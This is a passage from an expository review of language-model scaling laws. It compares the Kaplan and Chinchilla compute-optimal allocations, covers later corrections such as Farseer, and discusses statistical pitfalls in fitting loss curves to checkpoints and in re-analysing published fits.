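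They saw no bend at the upper end of any trend, but said one had to come because nobody can predict natural language perfectly. They also found that their laws would eventually contradict each other. Under the most efficient allocation of compute C, the amount of text grows only as about C^0.26, so the data law implies that the loss can fall only as about C^−0.03, while the compute law predicts C^−0.05. The two predictions cross at about 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens, a loss of 1.7 nats and 10^4 petaflop-days, a unit of 8.64 × 10^19 operations. They expected the laws to break down at or before that point, which they considered many orders of magnitude away, and warned that the figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model that DeepMind described in 2021, came close to that point in compute, using about 6,700 petaflop-days.

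### Three estimates of the best model size

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27, where C is training compute. With a thousand times more compute, a developer would train a model 155 times larger on 6.5 times more text. Kaplan and colleagues summarized this as "Big models may be more important than big data." Several developers then built very large models on similar amounts of text. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

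Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested this advice by training over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. No run completed a full pass over the dataset, so each run saw its tokens only once, and the training loss could stand in for the loss on new text. They estimated the best model size in three ways.

The envelope method used models of up to 10 billion parameters, each size trained for four different lengths of time. At each of 1,500 compute levels, the team found the run with the lowest loss. They then fitted a power law to the model sizes of those runs and found that the best size grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

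For its fixed-budget method, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" chose nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes at each, using fewer tokens for larger models. At each budget, loss plotted against model size is U-shaped, because small models lack capacity and large ones are trained on too little text. The paper fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point as the optimal size, which biases the estimate if the true curve is asymmetric. The optimal parameter count grew as compute to the power 0.49.

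The formula method fitted the Chinchilla law to the final losses of all the runs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

They read the constant as the unpredictability of the text, the N term as the extra loss that even a perfectly trained model of that size would have, and the D term as the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. Besiroglu and colleagues later found errors in this fit, and the worked examples above use their corrected constants.

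The best model size follows from the formula by calculus. Substituting D = C/(6N) leaves the loss as a function of N alone, and setting its derivative to zero gives

N^(α+β) = (αA / βB) × (C/6)^β,

so N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). Equal exponents would give exactly C^0.5, and the fitted ones give C^0.46. The allocation depends on how the two exponents compare, and the floor E drops out entirely. An error in the floor can still do harm indirectly, because it shifts the fitted exponents.

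The three answers, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, look alike, and the team concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion. But the number of tokens that each method prescribes for a model of a given size diverges outside the range of the sweep:

| Model size | Envelope | Fixed budget | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 20 billion tokens | 20 billion | 27 billion |
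| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 21 trillion | 27 trillion | 94 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 216 trillion | 292 trillion | 1,426 trillion |

The estimates for a one-billion-parameter model differ by a third, and those for a ten-trillion-parameter model by a factor of more than six. Part of the reason is that the frontier is curved. When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted straight lines separately to the first, middle and last thirds of their best runs, they got different slopes, and they warned that the best large models might be even smaller than they had projected. Their weighting of errors also matters. Counting large misses more heavily gave the small runs more influence on the fit, and the formula then predicted larger held-out runs poorly.

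The team tested the advice by training models. At a budget of 10^21 operations, a 2.8-billion-parameter model beat one of 4.7 billion, close to the size that Kaplan's law recommended. They then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. Its perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia articles was 7.16 against Gopher's 7.75, a difference of about 0.08 nats, though they cautioned that Chinchilla's larger training set might contain some of the test text. Chinchilla also did better on most other tests. These results are good evidence for the direction of the advice but much weaker evidence for the exponent, because comparing two large runs doesn't show where the best size lies.

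### Why two good fits gave opposite advice

Both teams fitted their own data closely, but for a thousand times more compute, Kaplan's team recommended 155 times more parameters and Hoffmann's team recommended 32 times more. Kaplan's team had used a single learning-rate schedule, planned for about 130 billion tokens, and measured losses partway through. This overstates the loss a model would reach if trained on less text, and Hoffmann's team argued that it contributed to Kaplan's conclusion that model size should grow faster than the amount of text. They also pointed out that most of Kaplan's models were far smaller than theirs.

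In 2024 two groups found other causes of the gap between the Kaplan and Chinchilla results. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of it to how each team counted parameters. A language model starts with a table, the embedding, that holds a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. Kaplan's team left this table out of the parameter count because the trend across models of different depths looked cleaner without it, and Hoffmann's team included it. The table makes up a larger share of small models because it grows in proportion to the model's width, while the rest of the network grows roughly as the cube of the width. By Pearce and Song's fitted relationship, the table accounts for 83 per cent of all parameters when the rest of the model has one million, half when the rest has ten million, and under 5 per cent when the rest has a billion.

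They tested the idea on loss curves simulated from the Chinchilla law for 20 models spanning Kaplan's range of sizes. They then estimated the best model size at each budget, excluding embedding parameters from the counts. The exponent was 0.74 with Hoffmann's constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models, of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embedding.

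Pearce and Song also fitted Kaplan's power law, which has no loss floor, to simulated losses. The losses came from a formula with a floor of 1.7 or 1.8 nats, yet the law fitted well over the simulated range, with an exponent of 0.066 or 0.069 compared with Kaplan's 0.057.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, used over 900 real training runs on models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They imitated Kaplan's recipe, then corrected it one step at a time. The table shows the exponent relating the best model size to compute on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text. R-squared here measures how well a straight line fits the logarithms of those two quantities.

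| Recipe | Exponent | R-squared | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan's recipe | 0.835 | 0.999 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer counted | 0.706 | 0.998 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.602 | 0.993 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.998 | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size and learning rate tuned, no decay | 0.497 | 0.997 | 14 to 16 |

The starting exponent is above 0.73 because Kaplan's figure before the batch-size correction was 0.88. The output layer, which turns the model's final numbers into a probability for every token, is large relative to a small model, as is the embedding. Leaving out the output layer understates the compute of the smallest models by about 90 per cent and of the largest by about 10 per cent.

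Warmup is the period at the start of a run when the learning rate climbs from near zero. Kaplan's warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.6 billion tokens, for every model size. At small compute budgets, the best run would have ended before the warmup did, so small models needed more training tokens than they should have. The best runs for larger models outlasted the warmup, so the measured best model size grew too quickly with compute. The batch size caused a similar problem, because at half a million tokens per step a small model trains for only a few hundred steps.

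Learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann's team had blamed, had little effect on the allocation, though it still lowers the loss. Matching the decay to each run moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the tuned recipe reached an exponent of 0.497 with a constant learning rate. Counting the output layer accounts for about two-fifths of the fall from 0.835, and the shorter warmup and the tuning account for about three-tenths each, though these shares might change if the corrections were made in another order. This explanation is fuller than Pearce and Song's. They found the largest single factor without large experiments, but their training runs used about a thousandth of the compute, and they did not find the warmup problem.

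The exponent fell from 0.84 to 0.50 while R-squared stayed between 0.993 and 0.999, and the recipe with the least accurate exponent had the highest R-squared. The flaws in Kaplan's recipe affected every model, but their effect shrank smoothly as models grew. An error that varies smoothly with size changes the slope of the fitted line, and R-squared does not measure whether the slope is right. A good fit shows that the runs follow a regular pattern under that recipe, but a different recipe can produce an equally regular pattern with another slope. Extrapolation magnifies the difference. If the first and last lines in the table agreed on the best model size at the sweep's largest budget, they would differ by a factor of about 30 at Chinchilla's budget.

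The same flaws distort loss curves. Porian and colleagues found that shortening the warmup and tuning the settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at small budgets but made little difference at large ones. Without tuning, the loss curve therefore starts too high and falls too steeply, which makes scaling look better than it is. With the tuned recipe, a power law with a floor fitted the best losses and extrapolated well. They used the tuned laws to choose the settings for a 901-million-parameter model with a larger budget, and its loss of 2.943 matched the predicted trend. Curves from most of the other recipes extrapolated poorly. Porian and colleagues suggest that a predictable trend is a sign of well-chosen settings. This is a useful diagnostic, but, as with Baidu's sweeps, tuning towards a smooth curve weakens the curve as evidence for the formula.

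### Exponents that change with model size

The Chinchilla law adds the effects of model size and data, so ten times more text lowers the D term by the same number of nats for a small model as for a large one. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Predictable Scale* with a much denser sweep and rejected it. The team, from the Chinese company StepFun and several universities, trained about 1,000 models, using roughly three million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. The main grid has 337 combinations of model size and token count. It covers 21 model sizes between 0.2 and 6.4 billion parameters, each trained on 11 to 18 token counts spaced by a factor of √2. The token counts run from one billion to 512 billion, though the largest models stop at about 100 billion.

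Their test subtracts the losses of neighbouring runs at the same model size:

R = L(N, D) − L(N, 1.41 D).

The subtraction removes the floor and the model-size term, so neither has to be estimated, which avoids the distortion that a wrong floor causes. If the Chinchilla law were right, R would fall as a power of D and would be the same at every model size. It did fall as a power of D, with an average R-squared of 0.98, but both its height and its exponent varied with model size. By the team's fitted formula, R is only about 0.0045 bits per character for a one-billion-parameter model at 100 billion tokens. The scatter around the fit is about 0.002 for the smallest models and 0.0004 for the largest, so a much sparser sweep could easily have missed the pattern.

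They named the resulting formula Farseer:

L = U(N) + B(N) / D^A(N).

It has the shape of a power law with a floor, but the floor, the coefficient and the exponent all depend on model size. The exponent is A(N) = exp(0.424 − 0.124 N^0.123). For three sizes in the sweep, this works out as:

| Parameters | Exponent A(N) | Share of the data term that ten times more text removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 billion | 0.42 | 62 per cent |
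| 1 billion | 0.31 | 51 per cent |
| 6.4 billion | 0.21 | 38 per cent |

A small model's loss gets close to its limit quickly, while a large model's loss approaches a lower limit more slowly. At 100 billion tokens, more text could still reduce the loss of the largest model in the grid by about four times as much as that of the smallest. The Chinchilla law uses one exponent for all model sizes, so it fits best near the middle of the range and errs at both ends. Farseer lets the effects of model size and training tokens interact, as Kaplan's older joint formula did.

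The Chinchilla law still has a high R-squared on the Farseer runs, 0.995 according to *Skaling* (2026), which proposes yet another formula. But Farseer extrapolates more accurately. Li, Zheng and colleagues trained a 25.1-billion-parameter model, nearly four times the size of the largest in the fit, and Farseer's prediction was off by 0.47 per cent. Over all their extrapolation targets, Farseer's average error was 0.50 per cent, against 2.68 per cent for the Chinchilla law. Farseer's error still grows with the distance of extrapolation. When they fitted it only to models of up to 1.9 billion parameters, its error on the 6.4-billion-parameter models was 0.6 per cent, ten times the error when the fit included models of up to 5.4 billion.

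The evidence that the exponent falls with size is stronger than the evidence for this formula, which has nine constants where the Chinchilla law has five. The team chose the shapes of A(N) and B(N) from a short list by comparing squared errors, and the best choice had an error of 0.1125, against 0.1148 for the runner-up. The formula also has no irreducible loss, because U(N) shrinks towards zero as the model grows without limit. That cannot be right for real text, but it does no harm within the sweep. The constants are also hard to find. An ordinary search from more than 30,000 starting points left errors about ten times larger than the team's own method, which fits the data term first and the rest afterwards.

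Li, Zheng and colleagues had to refit the constants for a second sweep, on a mix of English and Chinese text, but the same formula then fitted well. Whether to count embedding parameters is also still an open question. Pearce and Song recommend counting all parameters. When Li, Zheng and colleagues tried both definitions, they fitted equally well within the sweep, but leaving out the embedding cut the error at 25.1 billion parameters by more than a factor of four.

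Farseer also predicts that the best number of tokens per parameter rises as the budget grows, whereas it falls under Kaplan's law and stays roughly constant under Hoffmann's. Li, Zheng and colleagues note that recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 use high ratios. This is weak support for Farseer, because smaller models are cheaper to run, which gives developers another reason to train them on more text than is compute-optimal.

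## Fits to checkpoints from a single training run

Fitting a curve to a single run takes less training than a sweep of separate runs. Researchers save copies of one model as it trains, called checkpoints, measure the loss of each on the same held-out text, and regress those losses on the logarithm of the tokens processed so far. Twenty checkpoints spaced evenly along a 50-billion-token run require 50 billion tokens of training, while twenty separate runs ending at the same token counts would require 525 billion.

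### Why a checkpoint differs from a finished run

The late drop in loss when the learning rate falls comes from noise. Each training step uses a small sample of text, and while the rate is high, the randomness of the samples keeps pushing the parameters away from their best values. At a lower rate the noise averages out. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling with Collapse*, a study from the chip company Cerebras, that at a constant learning rate every step is the endpoint of a shorter run. The curve of checkpoint losses is then also a curve of final losses. With a decaying rate, a mid-run checkpoint still has noise that a shorter run would have averaged out by lowering its rate sooner.

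The effect on a slope can be large. On the one-billion-parameter curve used in the earlier examples, finished runs reach 2.428 nats at 50 billion tokens and 2.371 at 100 billion, a difference of 0.057. Suppose noise still adds 0.05 nats to the loss of a 100-billion-token run at its halfway point. Its checkpoint there has a loss of 2.478, so the loss falls by 0.107 nats over the second half. The apparent slope is 0.36 nats per tenfold increase in tokens, compared with a true slope of 0.19.

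Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, give the difference an explicit form. At Meta, they trained models of several sizes on a fixed number of tokens per parameter and fitted the loss at each fraction x of the way through training:

L(x) = [(1 − Φ(x)) L_offset + Φ(x) L*] + Φ(x) α C^β.

Here C is the compute of the whole planned run, L* is the floor for finished runs, and L_offset is another fitted constant. Φ describes the shape of the curve, which starts high and falls to 1 at the end of training. The halfway checkpoints of many runs therefore lie on one power law, and the finished models lie on another with the same exponent, −0.091, but a different floor and coefficient. Every such fit had an R-squared above 0.997. The twenty checkpoints of a single run each lie on a different power law, so a regression through them doesn't estimate the constants of any of these laws.

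Final losses at several token counts can be obtained without a separate full run for each. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) keeps the learning rate flat in a main run and branches ten "cooldown forks" off it, each of which decays the rate over the last 20 per cent of the tokens leading to its endpoint. If the endpoints are spread over a factor of 100 in token count, this takes about 1.3 times the tokens of the longest run, against about 2.5 times for ten separate runs. Each fork completes its decay, but the ten endpoints share most of their training history. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) instead corrects for the schedule afterwards, predicting the loss under various schedules from a run at a constant rate. On a dataset of small images, its method needed only one fitted constant for all the schedules, model sizes and training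 lengths.

### Eighty points from four runs

The data-ordering paper *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* based its forecasts on fits to checkpoints from single training runs. It recorded the test loss of each of its four models every 2.5 billion tokens up to 50 billion, which gave 20 checkpoints per model. For text in random order, the R-squared of loss against tokens was 0.992, 0.995, 0.998 and 0.997 from the smallest model to the largest. A fit of the four final losses against model size had an R-squared of 0.999.

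The learning rate followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak, so the checkpoints have the bias described above. The paper's methods add another bias by placing low-scoring text early in the run and high-scoring text late. A checkpoint taken at 10 billion tokens of a longer run has been trained mostly on low-scoring text, while a model trained by the same method on 10 billion tokens in total would have been trained on the full range. The formula predicts the same loss for both, yet R-squared for the ordered runs was between 0.993 and 0.999, as high as for random order.

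Even without these biases, the 80 checkpoints would provide less information than 80 independent measurements, because each one continues training from the last. A run with unlucky starting values or a poorly chosen learning rate tends to stay above the trend for many checkpoints in a row. If the errors of neighbouring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further checkpoint, a run's 20 checkpoints determine its average error only as precisely as 1.8 independent measurements would. Four runs then supply the equivalent of about seven independent measurements, or about 29 if the correlation is 0.5. The constants for model size are even less certain, because they rest on four sizes however often the team records the loss. Logging every half a billion tokens would have given 400 points but almost no new information about size.

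### Spurious regression

Economists met this problem long ago, because prices, incomes and money supplies also drift smoothly from one reading to the next. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) generated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. Each series had 50 points. They regressed one series in each pair on the other and applied a standard test at the 5 per cent level. About 5 of the 100 results should have been significant, but about three-quarters were, because the usual formula made the standard error of the slope 5.6 times too small.

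They then added more unrelated series to the regression and recorded the Durbin-Watson statistic each time. The statistic is the sum of squared differences between successive residuals, divided by the sum of squared residuals. It is close to 2 when successive residuals are unrelated and close to 0 when they are nearly equal.

| Regression on | "Significant" results | Average R-squared | Average Durbin-Watson |
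|---|---|---|---|
| One unrelated random walk | 76 per cent | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Five unrelated random walks | 96 per cent | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Step-to-step changes in one walk | 8 per cent | 0.004 | 2.00 |
| Step-to-step changes in five walks | 6 per cent | 0.012 | 1.99 |

The analogy with loss curves is limited because training clearly does lower the loss, and the logarithm of the token count is a fixed trend, not a random walk. The problem is closer to the one in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis* (1988), which analyses what happens when economists wrongly fit a time trend to a series. The usual F tests also could not reliably separate the competing explanations in that setting, but the Durbin-Watson statistic was informative. With loss curves, too, R-squared and the standard errors make a fit look much better than it is, so a wrong formula can appear precisely measured.

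In an original calculation, 20 checkpoints, spaced every 2.5 billion tokens up to 50 billion, lie exactly on the one-billion-parameter curve, as they would with a constant learning rate and no noise. A straight line fitted to loss against log tokens has an R-squared of 0.97 and a slope of −0.36 nats per tenfold increase in tokens, with a standard error of 0.014 by the usual formula. The true curve has a slope of −0.21 at the last checkpoint, ten standard errors away. Recording the loss ten times as often over the same stretch would cut the standard error to about a third but would not correct the slope.

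The Durbin-Watson statistic of that fit is 0.50, which reveals the error. Estima, an econometrics software company, describes a rule of thumb from Granger and Newbold's work that a regression may be spurious if its R-squared is larger than its Durbin-Watson statistic. Computing the statistic takes one line of code, so papers that fit checkpoints could easily report it beside R-squared.

Granger and Newbold also advise fitting changes as well as levels. They cite a regression of British consumption on spending and the money stock that had an R-squared of 0.99 in levels and −0.03 in yearly changes. For a training run, this means regressing the drop in loss between successive checkpoints on the token count. Subtraction removes the floor, as in the Farseer test, but makes random scatter more prominent.

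To get a standard error that accounts for the dependence between checkpoints of the same run, a researcher can draw whole runs at random with replacement, keep all the checkpoints of each run drawn, refit the curve, and repeat to measure how much the constants vary. This needs a fair number of runs. Four runs allow only 35 different draws, and when each run has a different model size, most draws leave out at least one size. Repeating a few runs with new random seeds would help more than adding any number of checkpoints.

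### A loss that fell and then rose

Dwyer (2026), in *A Quantitative Experimental Repeated Measures Study of Training Dynamics*, trained a small model in the style of Meta's Llama, with 4.26 million parameters, on an ordinary processor, repeating the run with six random seeds. The text was TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Dwyer measured the validation loss at the start and then about every million tokens up to 20 million. The average loss fell from 8.36 to 3.69 after one million tokens and to 2.80 after four million, then rose to 3.26 at ten million and 3.90 at 20 million. Losses differed between seeds by only a few hundredths of a nat, so the rise is not due to chance.

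A model trained on fresh text from the same source should not get worse by 1.1 nats, but one trained repeatedly on the same small sample easily can, because it memorises the sample. Dwyer mentions "corpus repetition" as one possible cause, along with model size and the learning-rate schedule, but does not give the size of the training text. TinyStories has about 480 million tokens according to *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024). Twenty million tokens would be about 4 per cent of that, so a run on the full collection would have repeated almost nothing. The runs therefore probably repeated a much smaller subset many times. The training loss would show whether the model was memorising, since it would have kept falling if so. Dwyer logged it but reports only the validation loss.

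A log-linear line through the checkpoints at one and four million tokens predicts a loss of 1.76 at 20 million, less than half the loss Dwyer measured. Dwyer's analysis of variance attributes 99.9 per cent of the variation in loss to the training interval, a figure as high as any R-squared in this literature, even though the loss curve changes direction. Studies can avoid confusion about the horizontal axis by reporting unique tokens and processed tokens separately. *Practical Scaling Laws* does this for its own TinyStories runs, some of which go through their data about 5,000 times.

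### The case for using every checkpoint

Despite these problems, checkpoints can improve forecasts. The best evidence is from *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. The paper collects loss records for 485 published models from more than 40 families, where a family is a set of models that share a recipe and differ in size or training length. The records cover 1.9 million training steps and include families such as Pythia, OPT, Bloom and GPT-3. Some of the data came from charts in papers whose models were never released.

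For each family with at least three models, Choshen and colleagues set aside the largest model, fitted the Chinchilla law to the rest by least squares, and predicted the largest model's loss at several late checkpoints. They measured the absolute relative error, which is the absolute difference between predicted and true loss divided by the true loss, and averaged it over those checkpoints. They fitted more than 1,000 laws this way, varying which models and which parts of each run they included.

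Fits that used only the end of each run did significantly worse than fits that also used intermediate checkpoints. The earliest checkpoints were an exception. For OPT and Pythia, the error was above 15 per cent with every checkpoint included, but between 4 and 10 per cent without the first 10 billion tokens, where the loss is noisy and sometimes spikes. Predicting a model's final loss from its own early checkpoints, without any smaller models, generally works from about a third of the way through the run.

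This result is consistent with the warnings about dependence. The Chinchilla law has five constants, and a family may have only four or five finished models, so final losses alone barely determine the fit. Checkpoints add information about the shape of the curve even when their errors are correlated. The biases from the learning-rate schedule also partly cancel in this test, because the target is a run from the same family whose loss has the same kind of bias. A forecaster who fits checkpoints from one schedule and predicts the final loss under another would not benefit from this cancellation. Choshen and colleagues assumed that the schedule had a negligible effect, and suggest that this assumption may be why the early part of training fits badly.

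The accuracy is also modest. The best error they typically obtained was 4 per cent, or about 0.1 nats at a loss of 2.4. On the one-billion-parameter curve, that is nearly the whole gain from increasing training tokens from 100 billion to a trillion. They argue that 4 per cent is enough for practical choices, because rerunning the same recipe with a new seed can change the loss by up to 3.5 per cent, and no widely adopted change to a model had a smaller effect. The method is certainly more accurate than assuming that the large model will be no better than the best small one, which gave errors averaging 18 per cent. But an error of 4 per cent may still be too large to tell whether a curve is flattening.

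Recent work gets much smaller errors by controlling the training recipe. Bergsma and colleagues divided each loss curve by its final value and plotted it against the fraction of training completed. Curves for models of very different sizes then lay on top of one another, provided that three things stayed fixed: the tokens per parameter, the shape of the learning-rate schedule, and the span of past updates that the optimiser averages over, relative to the length of the run. The curves from the published Llama 2 runs, which lacked these controls, did not line up. When the curves line up, developers can estimate a final loss from a partial run and spot trouble early. In one run of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, a numerical fault caused a departure from the shared curve well before the loss began to rise.

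Bu and colleagues went further and jointly fitted all the checkpoints from their smaller runs, on models of 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters. They then forecast the entire loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5 per cent of the measured loss at every point. This is the strongest argument for using checkpoints, because the formula accounts for each checkpoint's position in its run. However, with tokens per parameter fixed, the 7-billion-parameter run used only about 2.8 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Fixing that ratio also means the method cannot predict what would happen if a developer had more compute but no more text.

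### Abrupt drops behind a smooth average

A loss curve averages over many tokens, which do not all improve at the same time. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens and tracked the loss on individual tokens of a fixed validation text. They used no learning-rate decay, so the curve has no final drop caused by the schedule. The loss on a typical token stayed high, fell over a short stretch of training, and then levelled off at a lower value. The average over all tokens still followed a smooth power law after the first part of training.

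They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and called the midpoint of its drop the learning time. The drops had very similar shapes when aligned at their midpoints, but the learning times differed greatly. Many tokens were learned early and progressively fewer later, roughly following a power law. Common words were learned before rare ones, and books and general web text before reasoning and code. Replacing every token's drop with one average drop, while keeping the individual learning times, still reproduced the rate at which the total loss fell. In four smaller runs, which varied the mix of text and the tokenizer, the R-squared of that reconstruction was between 0.955 and 0.988.

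Some of this agreement is built in, because the sum of S-curves fitted to the token losses has to follow the average loss closely if the curves fit at all. The more informative result is that the timing alone is nearly enough to reproduce the average loss. Wang and colleagues also found that the loss on a given token dropped at a similar point in runs with different random seeds. They found the same pattern in sweeps of 50 separate runs with different token counts and 60 with different model sizes.

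The loss beyond the last checkpoint depends on tokens that the model has not yet learned, and the checkpoints contain little direct evidence about how many of those tokens there are or when their loss will drop. Extrapolating a fitted power law therefore assumes that the distribution of learning times continues in the same way. When Wang and colleagues used artificial arithmetic problems spread evenly over ten levels of difficulty, the loss fell in nearly a straight line against training steps, with no clear power law, which suggests that the shape of the curve comes from the mix of problems. They also lowered the validation loss 11 per cent faster by giving more weight to text whose tokens were due to be learned in the next stretch of training, although the curve fitted to the training loss had a higher floor.

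## Re-analyses of published fits

In a re-analysis, researchers refit the losses that another team measured and compare the constants. Because they train nothing new, any difference between the two fits comes from the fitting, whereas a new sweep would also differ in its text, tokenizer and training settings. The losses can be hard to get. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models for the Chinchilla paper but published no table of final losses, so later groups had to read them off the charts.

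### Recovering the Chinchilla runs

Besiroglu and colleagues, most of them at the research group Epoch AI, wrote a program to extract data from a chart in which each dot is one training run. The chart was saved as vector graphics, so its file lists the position and colour of every dot. A dot's position gives the model size and the compute, from which the token count follows, and its colour gives the loss. The colour scale has 256 shades, so each recovered loss is accurate to about 0.01 nats. They excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were up to 70 per cent higher than those of models with similar compute. They then refitted the Chinchilla law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to the other 240 runs, minimising the same measure of error that Hoffmann's team used.

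| Constant | Hoffmann's fit | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

B changes the most, but its change matters least because B is the size of the data term for a training set of one token, so even a small change in β changes it a lot. The new value of B is little more than one standard error from the old, while the floor E and the exponent β each moved by about four standard errors.

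The two sets of constants predict nearly the same loss in the middle of the sweep. For a one-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, both give 2.53 nats. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the original constants give 1.92 and the refit gives 1.97. With unlimited compute, the gap would grow to 0.12, the difference between their loss floors.

### Residuals and likelihoods

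The problem was clearest in the residual plots, where residuals from the constants Hoffmann's team published were not centred on zero, while those from the refit clustered tightly around it. The refit had the smaller error on 90 per cent of the runs.

This error could easily have gone unnoticed in R-squared. Suppose the losses in a sweep have a standard deviation of 0.4 nats and a formula is accurate except that every prediction is 0.03 nats too high. The error lowers R-squared by only about 0.006, yet 0.03 nats is about two-thirds of the loss reduction from doubling a one-billion-parameter model's training text from 100 billion to 200 billion tokens. In a residual plot, all the points would be on one side of zero.

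Besiroglu and colleagues also compared the likelihood of each fit, which is the probability of the measured losses if the formula is right and the noise follows an assumed distribution. They based the noise distribution on the Huber loss, so that the fit with the smallest error also has the highest likelihood, and let the size of the noise vary in each comparison.

| Constants | Log likelihood on the 240 runs |
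|---|---|
| Hoffmann's, as printed | 562 |
| Hoffmann's, before rounding | 838 |
| Refit | 880 |

A gap of 42 between the last two rows means that the measured losses are about 10^18 times more probable under the refit. The refit would have some advantage in any case, because its five constants were tuned to these runs. A likelihood-ratio test allows for this by doubling the gap and comparing it with the gains that five free constants would produce by chance, which gives a p-value of about 10^−16. The exact p-value is unreliable, since the test assumes independent errors and the right noise pattern far out in the tail, but the refit clearly fits these runs better.

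The refit also had an advantage because its constants were fitted to only 240 of the original 400 runs, and the best constants for 240 runs would differ somewhat from the best constants for all 400. Besiroglu and colleagues accounted for this with a separate test, which assumes that the 240 runs are a random sample of the full set, and it rejected the original constants just as firmly.

### A rounded exponent and a search that stopped early

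Restoring the digits lost to rounding closes 87 per cent of the gap in log likelihood between the constants Hoffmann's team printed and the refit. Their paper gives β as 0.28, but comments left in its source file give 0.2849. Because token counts are so large, the missing 0.0049 makes the data term about 13 per cent too large at 100 billion tokens.

The remainder came from the optimizer, which stopped before it had found the best constants. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over all the runs when they should have summed them. Dividing the total by a fixed number does not move its minimum, but the optimizer stops when its progress falls below a preset threshold, and averaging made each improvement several hundred times smaller. Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the Chinchilla paper, confirmed this explanation after Besiroglu and colleagues published their first version.

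The early stop had a practical consequence. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the original constants imply about 70 training tokens per parameter, against about 20 for the refit. Chinchilla had 20, and Hoffmann's two other methods also pointed to about 20, so the refit removed a contradiction inside the original paper. The exact ratios depend on the budget. An original calculation at Chinchilla's own budget gives:

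| Constants | Best model size | Best token count | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's, as printed | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Hoffmann's, before rounding | 41 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Refit | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

If the refit is right, a developer who used the unrounded original constants would end with a loss only 0.003 nats above the best possible, equivalent to wasting about 11 per cent of the compute. Loss changes very little near the best model size, which limits the harm from a bad fit but also makes the best size hard to determine from loss measurements.

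Besiroglu and colleagues list work that had already used the faulty constants: studies of the trade-off between training and running costs, an estimate of the carbon footprint of training, the plan for the small open model TeenyTinyLlama, and several of Epoch AI's own publications. Anyone reusing a published scaling law should take the constants at full precision and check them against at least a few of the original runs.

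### Bootstrap confidence intervals

Under the Chinchilla law, the best model size grows as compute to the power a = β/(α + β). Hoffmann's team reported a confidence interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455, which is so narrow that readers could see a sign of trouble without the data.

The usual way to get such an interval is the bootstrap, which resamples the runs with replacement, refits the law to each sample and measures how much the constants vary. Besiroglu and colleagues resampled their 240 runs 4,000 times and found a standard error of 0.018 for a. This gives an 80 per cent interval about 0.05 wide, about fifty times wider than the reported one. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval fifty times narrower would need 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000.

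The early stop also explains the narrow interval. In every bootstrap draw the search halted close to where it had started, so the constants barely moved from one draw to the next. When the search works and the five outlying runs are included, B rises to 12,530 with a bootstrap standard error of 61,650, so the data hardly constrain it, while a stays at 0.512.

*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) checked the correction with a more exact method of reading charts. It extracted data for 115 runs from another figure in the Chinchilla paper, using the coordinates stored in the PDF. It estimated a at about 0.50, with a bootstrap interval about 0.045 wide, over forty times the reported width. This rules out imprecise chart reading as the cause of the wide interval, but it is not independent evidence about the scaling law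 because the runs come from the same sweep.

Sun and Xiao also found that the narrow interval reappears if every bootstrap refit starts from the constants already fitted to the full data, a shortcut that saves time. Similarly, when Li and colleagues refitted the 245 recovered runs, a search that started at Hoffmann's published constants returned nearly the same constants, but a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit. A researcher who checks a published law by starting from its constants may therefore seem to confirm it even if it is wrong.

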